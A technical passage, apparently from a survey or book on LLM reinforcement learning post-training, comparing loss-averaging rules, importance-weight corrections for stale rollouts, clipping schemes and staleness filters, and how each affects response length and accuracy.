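Constant division produces noisier updates than per-response averaging because long responses have noisier gradients. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the variance of an answer's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. Under constant division, the longest answers therefore contribute most of the noise. For answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, their formulas give constant division 1.74 times as much noise, relative to the size of the update, as per-response averaging. A trainer would need about three times as many rollouts to bring the noise down to the same level. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off in Dr. GRPO.

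VL Norm is meant to avoid the trade-off. It multiplies the gradient of response $i$ by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\,\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j} T_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives constant division, and setting it to 1 gives the least noise. He, Luo and colleagues call the method unbiased for every value of $\alpha$. Their proof assumes that the lengths are fixed and that every response's gradient has the same expected value, whatever its length. But response lengths depend on the policy, and long and short answers can succeed at different rates.

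With $\alpha = 1$, VL Norm still gives the 100-token wrong answer ten times the penalty per token of the 1,000-token one, as in the original GRPO. VL Norm stops the overall size of the updates from shrinking as answers grow, but at this setting it keeps the preference for long wrong answers.

The extra noise mattered more on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, than on mathematics. On CountDown, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% with constant division, 81.1% with per-response averaging and 84.7% with VL Norm. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with constant division, 57.3% with per-response averaging and 59.2% with VL Norm at $\alpha = 0.75$. Answers to CountDown often ran past the length cap, which suggests that constant division does the most harm in runs with a lot of truncation.

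### Which rule is neutral?

Engineers still disagree about which averaging rule makes answers grow without improving accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends switching to per-response averaging when this happens, but Liu, Chen and colleagues identify that rule as a cause of the growth.

The disagreement is partly about what "bias" means. Verma wants every response to have the same total weight in the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues want the expected update to match the gradient of the expected reward, which requires the same weight for every token. No rule can meet both requirements unless all the answers are equally long. The table applies each rule to the two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and then to the group of eight with two right answers.

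| Rule | Weight per token, short : long | Total weight, short : long | Total weight, right : wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response averaging (GRPO) | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Token averaging (DAPO) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 3 |
| Constant division (Dr. GRPO) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 3 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |
| VL Norm with α = 1 | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

The definition used by Liu, Chen and colleagues is the relevant one for explaining changes in length, because it shows when the loss rewards something other than success. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supports this definition with a separate derivation. It starts from the expected reward of a whole response and arrives at a sum over the response's tokens, with no division by length. The result is an approximation that holds when the rollouts are nearly fresh.

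In arguing for the switch, Verma also mistakenly blames token averaging for diluting the penalty on long wrong answers, when per-response averaging causes that dilution. An earlier chapter of the same book describes the bias correctly, and the chapter that recommends the switch includes no runs comparing the two rules. The advice could still help if a run is unstable because long wrong answers dominate the update, the problem Huang and colleagues describe. If wrong answers are growing longer because their penalty is diluted, switching to per-response averaging would probably make the growth worse.

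### Separating the loss from caps and stale data

The averaging rule can also change the effect of a length cap. When truncated rollouts score as failures, the cap should discourage long work more strongly under token averaging than under per-response averaging, because these rollouts are the longest wrong answers in the batch. Under per-response averaging, each token in a rollout truncated at 64,000 tokens gets one-sixteenth of the penalty given to each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer. Under token averaging, the penalty per token is equal, so the truncated rollout has 16 times the total weight of the shorter answer.

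Stale data can also affect answer length through the loss. As policy lag grows, importance ratios tend to move further from 1, and clipping discards more of the data. If clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, as in GSPO, per-response averaging could shorten a model's answers even if the stale rollouts were no shorter than fresh ones.

To attribute a change in answer length to truncation or staleness, an experiment needs at least four runs: with and without that factor, under both per-response averaging and division by a constant $M$. A change that appears under both rules is unlikely to come from the divisor. $M$ should stay the same across the runs, because if it equals the length cap, doubling the cap also halves the loss.

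He, Luo and colleagues ran an experiment close to part of this design. On CountDown, they kept DAPO's token averaging and changed only the treatment of overlong answers. Masking overlong answers led to the longest answers, and a soft length penalty led to the shortest. The treatment of overlong answers is a credible cause of the difference in length here, at least under token averaging.

Researchers also need to record the lengths of right, wrong and truncated answers separately. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a run in which right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones mostly fluctuated between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. With averages of 4,000 and 10,000, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% would cut the overall average from 7,600 tokens to 6,400 even if neither kind of answer changed in length. Long wrong answers also do not prove that the divisor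 made them longer, because the reward in that run penalised length only in right answers.

To measure the loss formula's effect on answer length, the runs being compared should share the same problems, reward and checker. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average answer length grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, whichever checker the researchers used in training. They could not tell whether the extra text was useful detail, padding or a way of exploiting the reward. They also note that the length cap may have affected the checkers differently, because truncation rates varied.

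A penalty for drifting away from a reference model can also affect answer length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that this penalty grows with length if the trainer adds it up over tokens. At 0.0001 per token, a 10,000-token answer would lose a full point, as much as a correct answer usually earns.

Researchers should track the share of rollouts that are truncated throughout training, as Yang and colleagues did in the PAEC study, along with the shares of right and wrong answers that clipping removes. They should then test every model on the same problems with a length limit well above the training cap, because a lower limit can hide differences in length. They should also repeat each run with several random seeds, since a single unusual run can create a difference.

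## What does a stale rollout do to the gradient, and what can importance weights repair?

A stale rollout comes from an older version of the model, so its gradient reflects that version's behaviour instead of the current model's. In theory, importance weights correct this exactly. But exact weights become extremely noisy as rollouts get longer, so developers use approximate weights that correct only part of the error.

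### From expected reward to importance weights

Training needs the gradient of the expected reward under the current policy $\pi$, but stale rollouts come from a behaviour policy $\mu$. Writing the gradient as a sum over all possible rollouts, then multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu$, gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right],$$

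where $w(y) = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the importance ratio of the whole rollout. A rollout counts for more than one if the current version would write it more often than the old version did, and for less than one if it would write it less often.

Suppose the old version chooses a long method in half its attempts and a short one in the rest, while the current version chooses the long method in a quarter. Both write the same text once they have chosen. Of eight stale rollouts, about four use the long method. Each of these has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and each short one has a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The four long rollouts then count as two and the four short ones as six, which is the mix expected in eight fresh rollouts.

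Without the importance weights, the batch over-represents the long method. If the model had been moving towards that method instead, the batch would under-represent it. Stale data reflects the mix of methods from before the most recent updates, so it isn't inherently biased towards short or long rollouts.

The derivation works only if the behaviour policy gives some probability to everything the current policy might write, a condition *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. If the behaviour policy gives an output zero probability, that output is never sampled, so no weight can correct for its absence.

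### Token, prefix and whole-sequence ratios

The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of the token ratios

$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The gradient is also a sum of one term per token, so a trainer can choose how many of these ratios to include in each term. For token $t$ of a rollout with $T$ tokens, it can use the token ratio $r_t$ alone, the prefix ratio $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_t$, or the whole-sequence ratio $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T$.

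The whole-sequence ratio is the exact weight derived above. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, argue that the weight for token $t$ doesn't need the ratios of later tokens. Given the text up to token $t$, the product of those later ratios averages exactly 1 over the old version's continuations, so leaving them out preserves the average and reduces the noise. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*.

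Both proofs assume that each token has its own advantage, which depends only on the text up to that token. In practice, both teams follow GRPO and give every token the advantage of the finished rollout. The final reward depends on the later text, which the old version wrote, so the prefix ratio no longer gives the exact gradient. With the reward $R$ as the signal, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[r_1\cdots r_t\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\le t}\sim\pi}\left[Q^{\mu}(y_{\le t})\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t)\right],$$

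where $Q^{\mu}$ is the expected reward if the old version finishes the rollout. The true gradient needs the expected reward if the current version finishes it. If recent updates have raised the success rate of the long method from 60% to 70%, prefix weights still credit the decision to use it with 60%.

The token ratio corrects even less. In the example, the token that selects the long method gets the right weight of 0.5, but the thousands of tokens after it get a weight of about 1, because both versions write them with the same probability. The update then trains the later steps of the long method as if the model still used it half the time. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that token weighting gives the exact gradient of a substitute objective, in which the current policy chooses each token but the old policy writes everything before and after it.

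| Ratio used for token $t$ | What it corrects | What stays stale when every token shares the final reward | Variance of the log-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The choice of this token | The text before and after it | $\sigma^2$ |
| Prefix | This token and the text before it | The text after it | $t\sigma^2$ |
| Whole sequence | The whole rollout | Nothing | $T\sigma^2$ |

The last column assumes that the log token ratios are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Zhang and colleagues checked the growth along the prefix while training Qwen3-4B with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. At steps 50, 100 and 150, the standard deviation of the log-weight closely followed the square root of the token's position, as the formula predicts.

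### Why exact correction fails first on long rollouts

The cost of noisy weights can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted rollouts that would carry as much information as the weighted batch:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose the per-token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$, so that a typical token is about 2% more or less likely than when it was sampled. In a large batch of rollouts with $T$ tokens each, the effective sample size is then $e^{-T\sigma^2}$ times the batch size.

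| Rollout length (tokens) | Effective sample size | Out of 512 rollouts | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 492 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 343 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 | 30% | 154 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 9 | 0.14 |

The average weight is 1 at every length, so the correction remains unbiased. But at 10,000 tokens, most weights are near zero and a few are very large. The top 1% of rollouts carry about 37% of the total weight, compared with 4.5% at 1,000 tokens. In a mixed batch, most long rollouts would hardly affect the update, and occasionally one would dominate it.

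A small per-token change that is harmless in a short answer can drastically reduce the effective sample size in a long one. Halving the standard deviation to 0.01 would allow rollouts four times as long for the same effective sample size. But with in-flight weight updates, long rollouts also contain the stalest tokens, whose ratios have probably moved furthest from 1, so the effective sample size could fall faster in a real system than the table shows.

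The prefix ratio reduces variance mainly for the early tokens. At token 1,000 of a 10,000-token rollout, the whole-sequence ratio has about 109 times the variance of the prefix ratio. At the last token the two ratios are the same, so the final steps of a long solution are as noisy as they are with the whole-sequence ratio.

### How large is the error that token weights leave?

Token weights avoid this noise, but their remaining error can also grow with length. Hu and colleagues bound the difference between the true expected reward $J(\pi)$ and the substitute objective $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi)$ that token weighting optimises:

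$$\left|J(\pi) - \mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi)\right| \;\le\; 2D^2 A_{\max} \;\le\; T^2\,\bar{\kappa}\,A_{\max}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at position $t$, meaning the most probability that the change of version moves from some tokens to others. $D$ is the sum of $\varepsilon_t$ over all $T$ positions. $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage under the old policy. $\bar{\kappa}$ also measures the change per token, as the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies at each position, averaged over positions.

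The square arises because an error at token $t$ requires the policies to differ at that token and to have already produced different text before it. The probability that the earlier text differs is at most the sum of the earlier $\varepsilon$ values. Multiplying that sum by the $\varepsilon$ at token $t$, then adding the products over all positions, gives a total that grows with the square of the length if the change per token stays constant.

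The proof assumes that shorter rollouts are padded to a fixed maximum length, that both policies have the same prompts and environment, and that advantages are bounded. It uses the largest policy change over every possible preceding text, including text the model would almost never write. Doubling the length quadruples this upper bound, but not necessarily the error. Another bound in the same paper uses the average KL divergence over the old policy's rollouts and grows more slowly, as $T^{3/2}$, when that average is constant.

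Both bounds are loose. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the average total variation distance is about 0.008 per token. Even if the largest distance were no greater than that, the first bound would exceed 120 times $A_{\max}$ at 1,000 tokens, which is too large to constrain a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem is more useful as a reason to monitor how far a whole rollout has drifted than as a prediction of how much accuracy a run will lose.

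Hu and colleagues therefore keep the token weights and add a filter that drops an entire rollout when its average drift exceeds a threshold. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a policy lag of about four, with and without the filter, using token weights in both runs. After about 5,900 updates, average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 33.7% with the filter and 30.6% without it. The filtered run led at all seven evaluations after update 5,000, although this is one run of each kind, with responses of at most 8,192 tokens. (Whether such filters remove long rollouts more often is a separate question.)

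### What clipping and capping give up

Most large runs use some form of importance weight on tokens and limit it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers of asynchronous systems assume nearly fresh data is good enough for stable learning, so the theoretical proofs don't quite cover their results.

**PPO clipping** stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the update pushes it. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to a mask. A token with a positive advantage contributes only if its probability ratio is at most $1+\epsilon$, and one with a negative advantage only if its ratio is at least $1-\epsilon$.

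Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token's probability has risen from 10% under the old version to 13% now, a ratio of 1.3. The token drops out of the update if the rollout was correct, but stays in with its full weight of 1.3 if the rollout was wrong. When the data is fresh, clipping limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. But if the data is stale, a ratio can be outside the limits before the round begins, so the trainer ignores the token because of earlier updates. In the DLER experiments, clipping removed many tokens that begin a new line of thought, so the tokens lost are not always random.

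**Weight capping** keeps the token but limits its weight. It became well known through V-trace, the correction in IMPALA, a 2018 system that trained game-playing agents across many machines. V-trace lowers any ratio above a fixed cap to that cap. This reduces the noise, but the value estimates are then for a policy somewhere between the old and current ones.

Capping can also create a length bias. Capping the whole-sequence weights in the example at 2 would lower the average weight of a 1,000-token rollout from 1 to 0.94, and that of a 10,000-token rollout from 1 to 0.43. The longer rollouts would count for less than half of what they should, whether they were right or wrong. Capping each token ratio separately avoids this bias, but with a standard deviation of 0.02, the ratios would almost never reach 2, so the cap would have practically no effect. The token ratios would also not correct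 for how the probability of the surrounding text differs between the old and current policies.

**CISPO**, a method from MiniMax, limits the token ratio from above and below, then uses the result as a fixed multiplier:

$$\text{clip}\left(r_t,\; 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\; 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right) A\, \nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Unlike PPO clipping, CISPO lets every token contribute to the update, including rare words that begin a new approach. But it also keeps reinforcing tokens that have already become much more likely, which PPO clipping would prevent. In experiments by Lei and colleagues, CISPO collapsed even without added lag, though other developers have used it successfully.

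**GSPO** replaces the whole-sequence ratio with its geometric mean, $(r_1 r_2\cdots r_T)^{1/T}$. The standard deviation of its logarithm is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as rollouts get longer, whereas the standard deviation of the exact weight's logarithm grows. If a 10,000-token rollout is now 7.4 times as likely as before, GSPO gives it a weight of about 1.0002. This weighting is stable but hardly corrects the mix of rollouts. In practice, GSPO mainly uses the ratio to choose which rollouts to clip.

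Developers have not settled on one method. According to Li and colleagues, Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO's sequence-level clipping, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use token-level clipping.

### Do prefix weights work better in practice?

Prefix weights have done well in their developers' tests, but the results do not show that better correction is the reason. Zhang and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, with at most 8,000 tokens per rollout. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their prefix-weight method, CTPO, averaged 51.4% on four competitions, compared with 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%. Response length in the larger model grew similarly under all three methods, so the choice of ratio had little visible effect on it.

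With fixed limits on the prefix ratio, training clipped almost none of the early tokens but up to 20% of the late ones. CTPO widens the limits in proportion to the square root of a token's position, which kept the clipping rate at roughly 5–10% throughout. This raised the larger model's average from 55.7% to 58.8%, although most of the gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points.

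Other prefix methods use inexact corrections to control the noise. Lei and colleagues multiply each token ratio by the smallest ratio that came before it. That minimum never rises as the text gets longer, so the extra factor never gives a later token more weight than an earlier one. EPIC, from Li and colleagues, takes the geometric mean of the prefix ratio, which shrinks the correction much as GSPO does.

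Li and colleagues compared several methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, performing eight updates on each batch and averaging three runs. EPIC scored 39.3% across four mathematics benchmarks, DAPO 35.5%, CTPO 34.0%, GSPO 32.8% and GRPO 28.7%. DAPO scored above CTPO even though it uses ordinary token ratios and CTPO's weights are theoretically better. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit probably explains much of its 6.8-point lead over GRPO. With this much lag, the choice of clipping limits seems to matter at least as much as the choice of ratio.

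### Separating correction from the size of the update

In ordinary PPO, the old policy has two jobs. It supplies the denominator of the importance ratio, and it marks the point from which clipping measures the size of the update. Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman separated these jobs in 2022 in a method now called decoupled PPO, which AReaL later applied to language models. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, give its objective for one token as

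$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\;\min\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}A,\;\text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)A\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, the proximal policy, is a recent version such as the one at the start of the training step. The factor in front corrects for old data, and the clipping limits only how far the policy moves from the recent version.

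Suppose the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 10%, the proximal policy gives it 13%, and the current policy gives it 13.5%. The ordinary ratio is 1.35, so PPO would discard the token in a correct rollout. Decoupled PPO compares 13.5% with 13%, a change of only 4%, and keeps the token with a total weight of 1.3 × 1.038 = 1.35. It can therefore learn from stale tokens that PPO would discard, but the weight is still a token ratio, so it doesn't correct for the surrounding text. The first factor, the 1.3 ratio between the proximal and behaviour probabilities, also has no limit unless the developers add one.

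Computing the proximal probabilities requires an extra pass through the model, which took four to eight seconds per step in the A-3PO experiments. Li, Wu and Shen avoid this pass by interpolating between the old and current log-probabilities, with a weight of $1/d$ on the old log-probability at a lag of $d$ updates. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut training time from 16.1 hours to 14.5 and left the final score almost unchanged, at 0.623 compared with 0.627. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long rollouts.

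Guan and colleagues prove that this kind of interpolation only changes the limits on the original ratio and does not recover a separate reference policy. With A-3PO's rule, a limit of 1.2 on the clipped ratio becomes a limit of $1.2^d$ on the ratio to the old version, where $d$ is the lag. At a lag of four, that limit is about 2.07. Clipping therefore allows larger changes in probability for staler tokens.

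Some systems avoid the issue by keeping the lag small. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* describes one that uses unmodified GRPO. The paper does not claim that this system tolerates the larger lags studied with AReaL.

### Rollouts written by several versions

Token ratios still work when a rollout spans several versions, because the denominator of each ratio is just the token's probability under the version that generated it. In the earlier partial rollout of 14,000 tokens, the denominators come from version 10 for the first 8,000 tokens and from version 11 for the rest. Multiplying the ratios gives an exact weight for the whole rollout, provided that the system chooses the version for each token before sampling that token. Systems that load new weights between tokens meet this condition.

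Being a mixture does not make the exact weight any less noisy. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02 for the older part and 0.014 for the newer part, the effective sample size is about 1% of the batch.

The safest way to get the denominators of the importance weights is to store each token's probability when the model generates it. Recomputing the probabilities later requires the model version that generated the tokens, which the system may have deleted, and even that version can give different values. For example, if the generator loaded new weights partway through a rollout but kept its cached computations for the earlier text, the next token's probability depended on both versions, and neither alone would reproduce it.

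### Why the ratio is not 1 even without lag

Generation and training usually run on different software, which can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. Gholipour and colleagues attribute this to differences in numerical precision, low-level code and implementation. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Guan and colleagues also list compressed number formats, the way work is split among GPUs, and expert routing. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few parts of the network, and a rounding difference can change which parts those are, which alters the token's probability much more than rounding alone.

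The full ratio therefore combines two effects:

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{software mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from the generation software, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the training software would compute with the same old weights. At zero lag, the staleness factor is 1 before the first update, but the mismatch remains. If the mismatch alone had a standard deviation of 0.02 per token, exact correction would also fail at 10,000 tokens in a fully synchronous run.

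Guan and colleagues argue that mismatch and staleness need different limits. A mismatch is an error in either direction, so a filter should discard tokens whose mismatch ratio is too far above or below 1. Staleness should have PPO's limits, which depend on the sign of the advantage. Separating the two factors requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but asynchronous systems have often already discarded the weights needed to compute it. If developers substitute newer weights, the total ratio is still correct, but a strict mismatch filter also discards tokens just for being old.

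They tested the effect of this substitution on tool-using tasks with a maximum lag of three. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with a newer version as the substitute completed 65.4% of the retail tasks in one benchmark and 18.3% of the in-store tasks in another. With exact old probabilities, it completed 69.7% and 34.6%. The second gap may partly be luck, since those scores average only two attempts per task. Saving and reloading old weights added 150 seconds of processing time. Using a moving average of recent weights added only 34 seconds, and the model completed nearly as many tasks as with the exact method (67.8% and 33.4%).

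### What weights cannot restore

Importance weights correct only the rollouts that reach training. In the first example, four long rollouts with a weight of 0.5 and four short ones with a weight of 1.5 gave the long method its proper 25% share. A rollout's weight depends only on token probabilities, so if the system cancels two of the long rollouts, the other two still have a weight of 0.5 each, and the long method's share falls to 1/7, or about 14%.

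If the system cancelled each long rollout with a known probability of one half, doubling the weight of those that finished would restore the right average. In a real run, that probability depends on machine load and what else is running, and the standard importance ratio has no term for it. If the system cancels every rollout that uses a particular method, none remain to reweight. Masking a rollout has the same effect as cancelling it. A truncated rollout scored as a failure does reach training, but its weight multiplies a reward of 0 that might have been 1 if the model had been allowed to finish.

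## Do the filters against stale data remove long rollouts?

Some filters remove long rollouts more often than short ones, although none uses length as a criterion. An age limit does this because long rollouts grow stale while the model is still writing them. A rule that rejects a whole rollout over one deviating token does it too, because long rollouts have more tokens that can deviate. Both effects follow from arithmetic, but researchers have rarely counted rejected rollouts by length. The best available count shows that one widely used rule rejects short answers more often than long ones.

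### An age limit can work as a deadline

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* defines a rollout's age as the average policy lag of its tokens, which lets it split that age exactly into generation staleness and waiting staleness. Suppose version $v_t$ wrote token $t$, the trainer had reached version $c$ when the rollout finished, and it uses the rollout at version $j$. Adding and subtracting $c$ gives

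$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation staleness}} + \underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting staleness}}.$$

Only generation staleness depends on how long the rollout takes to write. With an update every five minutes and a steady writing speed, a 12-minute rollout finishes with a generation staleness of about one version, and a six-hour rollout with about 36. If both then wait for four updates, a limit of eight versions rejects only the six-hour one.

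Some filters only count policy versions. The rule in INTELLECT-3 discards a rollout if more than a set number of versions generated it. If that number were eight and updates came every five minutes, the rule would discard anything that took more than about 40 minutes, with much the same effect as cancelling slow rollouts. This time limit also depends on the hardware. If developers double the speed of the trainer, updates come twice as often and the limit falls to about 20 minutes, even with the setting unchanged.

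An age limit does little harm to long rollouts when most of the age comes from waiting. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* describes such a case, an unfiltered run with Qwen3-8B. Finished rollouts piled up faster than the trainer could use them, so waiting staleness kept rising while generation staleness stayed fairly steady. But the run limited responses to 8,192 tokens. In a system with a short queue and rollouts that last for hours, most of the age would come from generation.

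A small change in an age limit can sharply change the share of data it rejects. In *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match the predictions it makes when it can also see the solution. They tried four age limits on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Maximum lag (updates) | Rejected | Average lag of accepted data | Accepted samples per second |
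|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.9% | 3.79 | 6.96 |
| 6 | 10.7% | 5.35 | 9.22 |
| 8 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.27 |
| 10 | 0% | 6.20 | 10.22 |

These rates show how much data a reasonable-looking limit can remove. They don't show whether long rollouts are removed more often, because Wu and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens and their filter rejected responses in small batches rather than individually.

Filtering by group removes more rollouts. Under the optional rule in *TeleChat to Xing4*, one rollout that is too old removes its whole group. If each attempt at an easy problem had a 99.5% chance of passing the filter and each attempt at a hard one had a 95% chance, about 96% of easy groups of eight would survive, but only 66% of hard ones. These figures assume that each attempt passes the filter independently of the others. Attempts at the same problem tend to take similar times, so the real loss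 of groups is probably somewhat smaller.

### One deviating token can reject a whole rollout

Other filters measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the text, rather than the text's age. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two policies' predictions at every token, using the KL divergence over the full vocabulary, and mask the entire rollout if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. They argue that masking only the deviating tokens isn't enough, because the two policies still differ as much as before and the error builds up over the rest of the text.

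The threshold is the same for every length, but the chance of exceeding it is not. If each token has an independent probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, a rollout of $T$ tokens passes with probability

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, or one token in 10,000, about 90% of 1,000-token rollouts pass, but only about 37% of 10,000-token rollouts and 5% of 30,000-token rollouts do. Li and colleagues themselves write that this bias "systematically penalizes long reasoning chains".

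They recommend checking that at least 70% of rollouts pass, to test whether the method's assumptions hold. That check can miss the length bias. If 80% of the rollouts in a batch had 1,000 tokens each and 20% had 30,000, about 73% would pass even though the filter removed 95% of the long ones.

The formula is only a rough guide because tokens do not deviate independently. A change in the model may affect a whole passage, for instance if the model would now take a different approach there. When deviations cluster like this, the same number of them falls in fewer rollouts, so more long rollouts pass than the formula predicts. In-flight weight updates probably raise $p$ for the oldest text in a long rollout, which would make fewer long rollouts pass. Counting rejections by length would show which effect is larger, but the paper's experiments measured only stability and accuracy. With thresholds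 of 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average, Qwen3-8B-Base trained stably and improved on AIME 2025.

The same arithmetic applies to any rule that a single event can trigger. Solar Open 2 excludes rollouts that failed because the sandbox broke, which avoids penalizing the model for failures it didn't cause. But if the sandbox had a 0.1% chance of breaking at each tool call, the rule would exclude about 1% of rollouts with 10 calls and 26% of those with 300.

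### Does filtering by age favour easy problems?

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, which introduces the PACE filter, provides the most direct evidence that filters against stale data can remove long rollouts. It reports an experiment in which a fixed policy attempted mathematics problems with a Python tool. Groups of attempts with lower accuracy tended to be staler. Because the policy did not change, stale weights cannot have caused the wrong answers. It is more likely that harder problems took longer.

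The paper also tests a simpler variant of PACE that rejects the oldest groups first. Late in a run on mathematics without tools, this variant earned more training reward than a synchronous run with the same settings. The paper says the difference may partly reflect "a shift toward easier training data". The variant scored lower than the synchronous run on benchmark problems outside the training set, which fits that explanation.

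The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of competition problems, at each run's best evaluation in the first 300 updates.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-4B, Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| Asynchronous, oldest groups rejected first | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| Asynchronous, full PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

Filtering by raw age still beat no filtering. Without tools, it recovered 2.86 of the 4.73 percentage points that asynchronous training had lost. Even if the filter was discarding harder problems, fresher data helped more than losing those problems hurt. A developer choosing between a biased filter and no filter may do better with the biased one.

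The results with the Python tool are even more favourable. Training with the raw-age filter scored slightly higher than synchronous training, even though stale groups were harder in that setting. The filtering did not visibly lower the average score within 300 updates.

The bias may not explain all of the remaining gap between the raw-age filter and full PACE, 2.09 points without tools, because the two filters also differ in which stale data they keep. On one of the six tests, HMMT 2025, the raw-age filter scored slightly higher. The runs also don't isolate the benefit of choosing by age, because both filters shorten the queue, which makes all the remaining data fresher. Gholipour and colleagues recommend a control that discards the same share of rollouts at random, to separate the effect of a selection rule from the effect of using less data. PACE's developers compared several ranking rules,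 but not a random one.

Their filter accepts or rejects whole groups, so it could bias which problems the model practises, but it can't remove the slow attempts at a problem and keep the quick ones. The runs without tools also penalised responses that used more than half of the 8,192-token limit. The evidence is therefore more about problem difficulty than response length, and it comes from responses much shorter than those where age limits should matter most.

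### Measuring drift instead of age

PACE treats the two kinds of staleness differently to avoid the bias. It first uses the size of the queue to set a target for the share of rollouts to reject. If developers want 200 finished rollouts in reserve and 300 are waiting, the target is a third. PACE smooths this target over recent steps, and it rejects nothing when the queue is short.

It then decides which rollouts to reject. Whenever the system loads new weights partway through a rollout, the new version calculates how probable it finds the text so far. The drift score is the average absolute change in log-probability over the $m$ tokens it checks:

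$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left|\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\mu(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})\right|.$$

PACE ranks this score against recent ones and converts the rank into a weight between 0 and 1. At the default setting, the weight is about 0.01 for a score at the 25th percentile, 0.5 at the median and 0.99 at the 75th percentile. PACE multiplies the rollout's generation staleness by this weight, then adds its waiting staleness to get the rollout's effective age.

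Suppose a long rollout has a generation staleness of 6, a waiting staleness of 1 and drift at the 25th percentile. A short one has a generation staleness of 1, a waiting staleness of 4 and median drift. Their raw ages are 7 and 5, so a filter on raw age would reject the long one first. Their effective ages are about 1.1 and 4.5, so PACE would reject the short one first.

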